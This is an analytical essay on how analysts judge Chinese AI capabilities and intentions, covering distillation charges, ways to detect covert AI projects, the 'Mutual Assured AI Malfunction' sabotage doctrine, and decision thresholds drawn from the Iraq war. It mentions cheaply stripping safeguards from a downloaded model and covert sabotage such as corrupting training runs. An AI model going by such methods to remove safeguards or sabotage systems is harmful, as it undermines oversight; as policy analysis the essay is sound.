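In November 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Their chairmen wrote in the foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee has posted, that one could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's own developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. This example implies a lag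 of about five months, barely different from six. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* puts the usual lag of open models at six to eight months. The chairmen's better argument was that people can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, which would be worrying whatever the exact lag.

All these estimates are limited because they compare only models that outsiders can test. The developer of Mythos Preview had a stronger model than the public could use, and a Chinese company could have one too. The gap between what Chinese companies have and what they show may be small at present, because a company that needs customers has good reason to release its best work. But the House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American analysts would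 lose their best evidence, much as they did when inspectors left Iraq in 1998. They would then have to avoid treating the lack of new public models as a sign of secret progress, since a government might restrict access for commercial reasons or to keep hackers away from the models.

### What the distillation charges establish

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do it with their own models. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic complained that Chinese companies were distilling their models on a large scale without permission. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made the same accusation in April.

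In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) in millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. The agencies described companies sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers and connecting through "transfer stations", intermediaries that conceal who is asking. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another.

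The account activity is the best-documented part, because it took place on American companies' own computers. SCSP gives Anthropic's figures for exchanges with its Claude models:

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Anthropic also reported about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP labels all this as allegations by the provider and notes that the counts cover different periods. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but it could easily count exchanges. Identifying who was behind them is harder, because transfer stations are meant to hide that. Some of the traffic may not have been distillation, since MiniMax also used Anthropic's programming tool for its own software development, according to the advisory.

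Estimates of how much Chinese AI ability comes from distillation rest on inference. The three agencies concluded from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' work. But scale is a poor measure of distillation's contribution. DeepSeek has the smallest count in the table, yet when it released R1, it reported passing much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models with only about 800,000 examples. A modest number of well-chosen exchanges could therefore contribute more than millions of careless ones.

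Some of the dates in the advisory's evidence about DeepSeek don't fit. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them came out after R1 did, so they cannot have contributed to the model that caused the shock of January 2025. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of both models, which may explain most of the list. But treating the advisory as an explanation of the original R1 would go beyond what it says.

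Test scores cannot settle the question either, because Chinese models would catch up whether their makers were copying or doing good engineering. As SCSP puts it, "Convergence does not establish causation." A better test would be whether Chinese progress slows sharply when American companies manage to block the accounts. If it does, distillation probably accounted for much of it. The answer would also help estimate hidden capabilities, because a company that relies on its own research could get far ahead of released American models in secret, which would be hard for a company that depends on copying them.

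There is even less evidence about who directed the campaigns. The agencies wrote that they took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as American intelligence analysts now must, they meant a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and the government could have been aware of the campaigns without ordering them. In their foreword, the House chairmen dropped the qualification and wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap." One finding in their report is that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

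The House report supports the advisory but is only partly independent of it. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees relied on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. The September advisory was among their sources, and they also consulted leading AI developers. Several documents that seem to confirm one another may therefore rest on the same few companies' records. The report's classified annex could contain separate evidence about the Chinese government's role, but the public cannot check, just as it could not see the classified estimate on Iraq behind the White Paper.

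China's replies do not help much, because a government would probably say the same things whether or not the charges were true. On 9 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning asked the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and credited Chinese progress to self-reliance, but said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

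In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson responding the same day called the charges groundless but defended distillation as a common practice, said American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. The spokesperson was closer to disputing what is allowed than to denying that the distillation happened. The comparison with American companies is weaker than it sounds, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to use, while the American complaint is about false accounts and violations of the terms of service.

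### Looking for a secret project

The researchers who have thought hardest about finding hidden AI projects are those who study how states could verify an AI treaty. They usually assume more cooperation than a rival would give a foreign spy agency, so their estimates are somewhat optimistic for an agency working alone.

| Method | What it can find | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts | Smaller or disguised sites |
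| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | The utility has to share them, and small sites look like ordinary businesses |
| Chip tracking | Who bought most chips | Smuggled chips, and where the buyer put them |
| Customs and financial records | Equipment purchases, chip rentals, hiring | Front companies, and ordinary business that looks the same |
| Inspections | The chips in a building and, with special equipment, what they run | Sites nobody has declared or suspected |
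| Interviews and whistleblowers | The purpose of a project | Loyal staff, and people who lie |

The great advantage of satellites is that nobody needs permission to use them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) was especially optimistic about infrared images, because chips give off heat that is hard to mask. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site equivalent to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs cooling towers or big chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

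DeepSeek says it trained V3 on about 2,000 chips in under two months. A cluster that size is well below what satellites can reliably detect, and half as many similar chips would have needed less than four months. The strongest models of 2026 take far more computing power, so a rival trying to build the world's best model would be easier to detect. But a rival could have built a model as startling as R1 was in 2025 in a building that satellite analysts would have overlooked.

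Electricity records have the same problem. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check. But a 100-chip site uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of those. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, and that developers can spread a training run over several sites. It recommends tracking the chips instead, since only a few companies can make them.

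Chip tracking has gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest belong to smaller companies that researchers could identify with more work, which might leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This is sensible, but the limit isn't evidence that such a cluster exists. American analysts made a similar mistake when they turned gaps in Iraq's records into an estimate of its chemical stockpile.

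Finding more Chinese data centres can also make it look as if China is building more of them than it is. Epoch AI has so far located only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips. As it and the intelligence agencies look harder, they will find more Chinese data centres, including some that are years old. Similarly, in 2002 analysts saw more trucks at Iraqi depots partly because satellites were taking more pictures.

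Inspectors could learn more than any of these methods reveal if a state let them in. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would record what a chip is doing, either built into the chip or attached to its cables, but engineers have yet to build or test many of them. They suggest that if a state refuses to cooperate, others could presume it has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That rule may work in a treaty, because a state could otherwise avoid being caught by refusing every visit. But using it to estimate what the state is doing repeats the mistake made about Saddam's palaces, because a government might keep foreigners out of a data centre to protect trade secrets, military work unrelated to AI or its citizens' data. The paper also proposes treating the refusal itself as an offence, which is better because other states can then penalise it without claiming to know what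 is in the building.

Only a person or an intercepted message is likely to reveal what a computing run is for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore puts whistleblowers first among methods for finding covert projects, and suggests rewarding them with money and with asylum for their families. Such rewards would probably bring in real informants, but they would also attract people like Curveball, who told German intelligence false stories about mobile weapons plants while seeking asylum. In an example with invented numbers, an agency hears from four honest informants and one liar when it offers nothing, and from eight honest informants and eight liars when it offers a reward. It learns of twice as many real projects, but the share of informants who are honest falls from 80 to 50 per cent, so the reward is worth offering only if the agency can check their stories.

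These warnings about rewards, refused visits, missing chips and growing catalogues are inferences from the Iraqi record. Work on AI verification has tended to take other lessons from it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws a lesson about false negatives from the programme that inspectors missed before 1991 and the stronger inspections that followed. Scher cites Lord Butler's review of British intelligence on Iraq and other countries as a guide to methods of finding covert weapons programmes. The review is useful for that, but it also records how those methods produced a false alarm.

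Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than those weapons programmes were. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, one of them DeepSeek's V3, took no more computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide, and he knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Testing ideas at full scale takes many more chips, which gives outsiders a better chance of detecting the work. Probably no more than tens of thousands of people can advance the field, so an agency could also follow many of them and notice when some disappear from public work.

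That may not last, because companies are automating their research. If a secret project can replace most of its staff with AI systems, fewer people will know what it is doing. An agency will then have fewer chances to recruit one of them, or to learn about the project when they change jobs, attend conferences or ask for asylum.

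## Judging a rival state's intentions for AI and when to act on suspicion

Even if an intelligence agency knew exactly which AI models a rival could build, it would still have to work out what the rival meant to do with them. Chips and data centres leave traces, but an intention may exist only in a few people's minds, and they can change it overnight. Their intentions can also be a poor guide to what they are doing now. Saddam Hussein hoped to have banned weapons again one day, but he had no programme to build them.

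A large country may not have a single intention. In China, party leaders, the armed forces, ministries and many competing companies make decisions about AI. Their preparations look alike from outside because a company building a better programming assistant needs much the same chips and engineers as an army building better cyberweapons.

### Innocent reasons for secrecy

Secrecy about AI is tempting evidence of a hostile plan, but companies and governments have several ordinary reasons for it:

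| Reason | What they would hide | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods and data | They hide these from domestic competitors too. |
| Security against theft | Model files, building layouts, names of key staff | They protect purely commercial models in the same way. |
| Embarrassment | Failed training runs, wasted subsidies, reliance on foreign models | The hidden results turn out to be worse than the public claims. |
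| Fear of export controls | The number and origin of their chips | They are open about their models but not about their chips. |

DeepSeek fits the last row fairly well because it has published its models and much of its method, but not how many chips it owns.

Governments also have good reason to become more secretive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges them to protect the files of the most powerful models from thieves and terrorists. A government that followed this advice would look more suspicious to its rivals even if its aims had not changed. When nearly every serious AI developer keeps secrets, secrecy has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is little evidence of a rival's intentions. Analysts can learn more from a change that the ordinary reasons for secrecy do not explain, such as a company withdrawing its best model from paying customers at home.

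### The dispute over China's aims

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Commission member Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Another member, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed".

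Some good evidence supports this view. In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Some leading Chinese companies openly aim higher. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Chinese companies also have to assist their government when it asks, and their best models are only months behind American ones, so Beijing could start a crash programme quickly if it chose to.

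The journalist Garrison Lovely looked in the USCC's report for evidence that China was already pursuing AGI. According to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the report's 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always in recommending that the United States build it. Lovely also found that China's 2017 AI plan set a target for the industry that he valued at about $190 billion by 2030, not far above a commercial forecast of $155 billion. That target suggests ordinary industrial growth rather than AGI, which could transform the whole economy. But the plan predates today's language models, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing wants now.

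In March 2026 Kyle Chan argued in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese companies were competing mainly to make AI efficient, get people to use it and build it into physical products. Chan (2026) told a House committee the next month that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. The work on efficiency is weak evidence of this, because companies that cannot buy enough advanced chips would need efficient models whether or not they wanted AGI. Beijing's policy of spreading AI through the economy is better evidence, since export controls did not force that choice.

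The companies' business models also support Chan's argument. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* reports that Alibaba gives its models away to attract cloud customers, that DeepSeek does so to attract researchers, and that MiniMax earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. These businesses do not look like parts of a secret state project, though one could exist alongside them.

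Lovely's article also reproduces a comment about the physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science. After meeting investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024, Hsu reported finding no interest in an AI arms race there. His report carries some weight because it went against his usual view, but it dates from before DeepSeek's success.

Kuiken drew a different lesson from that success. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying of China, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" and "We should assume that at all times." This may be a sensible precaution for someone planning American defences, but as an estimate of what China has, it is a presumption like the one that formed about Iraq, because no Chinese release, good or bad, could count against it.

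Some people who warn of an AI race with China also profit from American spending on AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won several defence contracts. American chip makers that want to sell to China have an interest in playing down the race. Both motives are reasons to check the figures, though neither makes a claim false.

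Separating four claims resolves much of the disagreement. Chinese companies want AGI, and the Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI, as both have said publicly. Whether the government puts AGI ahead of other uses of AI is less clear, and Chan's evidence suggests that it does not. Nobody has published good evidence that it is running a secret crash programme, and it would be a mistake to treat evidence of the companies' ambitions as proof of one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar judgment in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

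Chinese analysts could easily misread the United States in the same way. The USCC is an official American body, and it called for a race to AGI in plainer terms than anything in the 2017 plan. But the USCC can only advise, and its recommendation does not show that Washington has a secret project.

### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task) could dominate all others. A state that lost control of such a system would endanger everyone. They therefore predict that rivals would sabotage a project to build one before it succeeded, and that fear of sabotage would discourage states from starting. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The name is slightly misleading, because nuclear deterrence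 relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of an attack to prevent a future danger.

Their proposed ladder of escalation begins with spying on developers, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. To prevent mistakes, they want states to explain this ladder to one another, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

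Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, set out four objections in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). All concern what rivals can observe. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to him and other critics. The table gives the part of their reply that comes closest to answering each point:

| Arnold's objection | Reply |
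|---|---|
| Chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. | Inspections and other transparency measures can supplement spying. |
| A breakthrough may come too fast for rivals to notice and respond. | Most projections give automated research months or years to reach superintelligence. |
| Rivals cannot watch many laboratories at many sites. | The leading work still needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. |
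| Spying can itself cause escalation, especially if it helps the spy to catch up. | Intelligence agencies would spy on rival AI projects anyway. |

Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and order sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is a danger of any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM would replace unplanned attacks with a more predictable system.

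Whether they are right depends on what states would do without such a doctrine. If states would attack anyway, agreed rules and inspections can only help. If they would otherwise hesitate, a doctrine that makes sabotage the expected response to suspicion could turn more false alarms into attacks. Even rare mistakes would add up. If two states each had a 1 per cent chance every month of wrongly deciding to attack, there would be a 70 per cent chance of at least one mistaken attack within five years.

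The doctrine also needs a recognisable trigger. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the trigger in nuclear deterrence is a nuclear attack. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous research, in which AI systems design their successors without people, as the trigger. They add that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity, as it does when the United States threatens to respond to a devastating cyberattack. But a laboratory where AI systems do nine-tenths of the research would look much the same from outside as one where they do all of it.

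Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, identify another difficulty. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere.

Part of the reply repeats a mistake analysts made about Iraq. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state refuses transparency and fortifies its data centres despite repeated warnings, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a state under threat of sabotage would want to protect its data centres whatever it was doing inside them, just as Saddam would have kept inspectors out of his palaces whether or not he had weapons.

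### How sure a state should be before acting

A state that suspects a rival can make two mistakes. It can act against a threat that does not exist, or fail to act against one that does. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real. If the state acts, it risks the cost of a false alarm, and its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. If it waits, its expected cost is *p* × the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse off it would be than if it had acted. The two are equal at a threshold, *p\**:

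*p\** = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Acting is the better choice when the probability that a suspicion is correct is above the threshold. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A state that always acted on suspicions with exactly a 10 per cent chance of being correct would be wrong nine times out of ten, but its choices would still be reasonable by its own weighing of the two harms.

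The formula is easy to misuse, because the cost of a miss includes only harm that acting would have prevented. If sabotage would stop the rival's project only a third of the time, the cost of a miss falls from nine to three and the threshold rises to 25 per cent. Each possible response also has its own threshold, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| Response | Cost if the threat is not real | Cost of not responding if it is | Threshold |
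|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation or a visit | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Sabotage the project covertly | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Bomb the data centre | 300 | 100 | 75% |

A government that thought the threat 20 per cent likely should ask questions but take no action against the data centre. It can also lower its risk of both acting on a false suspicion and failing to act on a real threat by gathering better evidence before it decides.

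For superintelligence, some people think a miss would be so bad that almost any suspicion would justify action. If a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent. But a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed country could also start a catastrophic war, and counting that harm in full too raises the threshold steeply.

### The reasoning after September 2001

Vice President Dick Cheney reasoned in much this way after the attacks of September 2001. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response". A threshold of 1 per cent implies that missing a real threat is 99 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. That ratio may be defensible when the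 action is questioning a few scientists, but not when it is invading a country.

The false alarm over Iraq led to a war that lasted more than eight years and killed almost 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. Failing to act on a real threat in early 2003 would also have been less dangerous than it looked, because inspectors were inside Iraq and the invasion force could have waited. Cheney said that officials were sure, and they did not tell the public that they were acting on a small chance of disaster.

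Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, draws lessons from this period in *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*. Before the September 11 attacks, the officials who wanted to remove Saddam were only one of several factions in the Bush administration. The attacks had nothing to do with Iraq, but they seemed to confirm this faction's worldview and made the faction dominant. The public began to call for an invasion only after the administration had argued for one. Officials also feared that worse attacks might follow. War games in which terrorists spread smallpox in an American city had especially frightened Cheney. The government also carried out its policy badly.

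Shlegeris thinks that an AI disaster on the scale of those attacks could likewise lead to extreme policies only loosely connected to what had gone wrong. One reader replied that the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 was a small example. Many people argued that R1 made export controls on chips more important, but the reader thought it probably strengthened opponents of the controls.

The pattern does not always hold. Shlegeris notes that governments did not react to Covid-19 by preparing for much worse diseases. He also explains Saddam's refusal of inspections partly as a bluff against Iraq's neighbours. Iraqi records do not support that explanation, but Shlegeris's lessons about Washington do not depend on it. They suggest asking, after a shock, whether the new evidence has changed the probability that a rival is dangerous or only the influence of people who already thought so.

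### Declarations and the cheater's dilemma

Many proposals for reducing suspicion would have states declare their AI chips and data centres and let inspectors check them. A state that has broken rules would then face the cheater's dilemma. If China declared every advanced chip in the country, it would reveal the smuggled ones, and Washington might respond by tightening export controls and prosecuting the suppliers. If China left those chips out, inspectors who found them could mistake an attempt to hide smuggling for an attempt to hide a secret project.

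A state could escape this trap more easily if other states promised in advance not to punish what it disclosed. In the earlier example of Saddam's choice, disclosure lost him 3 points and relief from sanctions was worth 10, so he needed a 30 per cent chance of relief to make honesty worthwhile. If an amnesty had reduced the loss to 1 point, a 10 per cent chance would have been enough. The promise would have to be credible, and an American president might struggle to make it so because the country's export controls come from several laws and agencies.

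Iraq's experience also suggests keeping records. A company that deletes its training logs, or scraps old chips without witnesses, may be unable to prove later what it trained or what happened to the chips. States could agree at the start how to treat unexplained gaps in the records, instead of leaving each side to assume the worst.

Another drawback of inspections under MAIM is that a full list of a country's data centres would help a rival sabotage them, and the government asking for the list might be the one threatening the sabotage. Saddam had a similar problem when inspectors working with American intelligence wanted to learn how his bodyguards operated.

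### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are still far from inspections. In May 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington that September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but made no major breakthroughs.

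Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also described the agreement in different words. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI throughout.

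President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

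The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

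These agreements create ways to talk, but they don't limit AI development or give either side a right to check what the other is doing. The incident channel could still prevent some false alarms. Details that the other side could verify, such as the origin of a runaway program or the owner of a new data centre, would help much more than a bare denial, which would do little.

### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

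Iraq in 2002 was poor, isolated and under sanctions, and it could not seriously threaten American territory. China is a nuclear power with an economy comparable to that of the United States. Washington cannot force it to accept inspectors, and a mistaken attack would do far more harm than the invasion of Iraq did, so the threshold for acting on suspicion should be higher. The evidence is also better, because foreign analysts can download and test Chinese models, whereas by 2002 American intelligence had seen almost nothing of Iraq's weapons work for four years.

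Analysts also face a different question with China. With Iraq, they had to determine whether the country had banned weapons, which it had promised not to have. China plainly has a large AI industry, which no treaty forbids, so analysts have to judge the industry's purpose and how advanced it is.

American suspicion could help create the Chinese programme that Washington fears, whereas it could not create an Iraqi arsenal. If Washington races because it believes Beijing is racing, Chinese leaders may decide they must race too. Rendall and colleagues warn of this, and add that AI is hard to count and can deceive both sides about who is stronger. Both governments could therefore enter a crisis expecting to win.

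Waiting for better evidence is riskier in AI because the technology changes quickly. Another six months of inspections in Iraq would have done little harm to the United States, because Iraq was not getting much stronger. In AI, six months can be longer than the gap between the leading American and Chinese models. An estimate of China's capabilities or plans may be out of date before officials finish debating it. A government could respond by acting on weaker evidence, but it could also prepare inexpensive, reversible measures in advance and update its estimates more often.

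Underestimating China is also dangerous. R1 surprised senior American officials, and Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 was far larger than anyone had thought. The memory of the false alarm in 2003 could lead analysts to overcorrect, just as the memory of underestimating Iraq in 1991 did before 2003. If an analyst thinks that a dangerous project is 15 per cent likely but reports 5 per cent for fear of repeating the Iraq mistake, an official whose threshold for acting is 10 per cent will do nothing, even though the analyst's real estimate is above that threshold.
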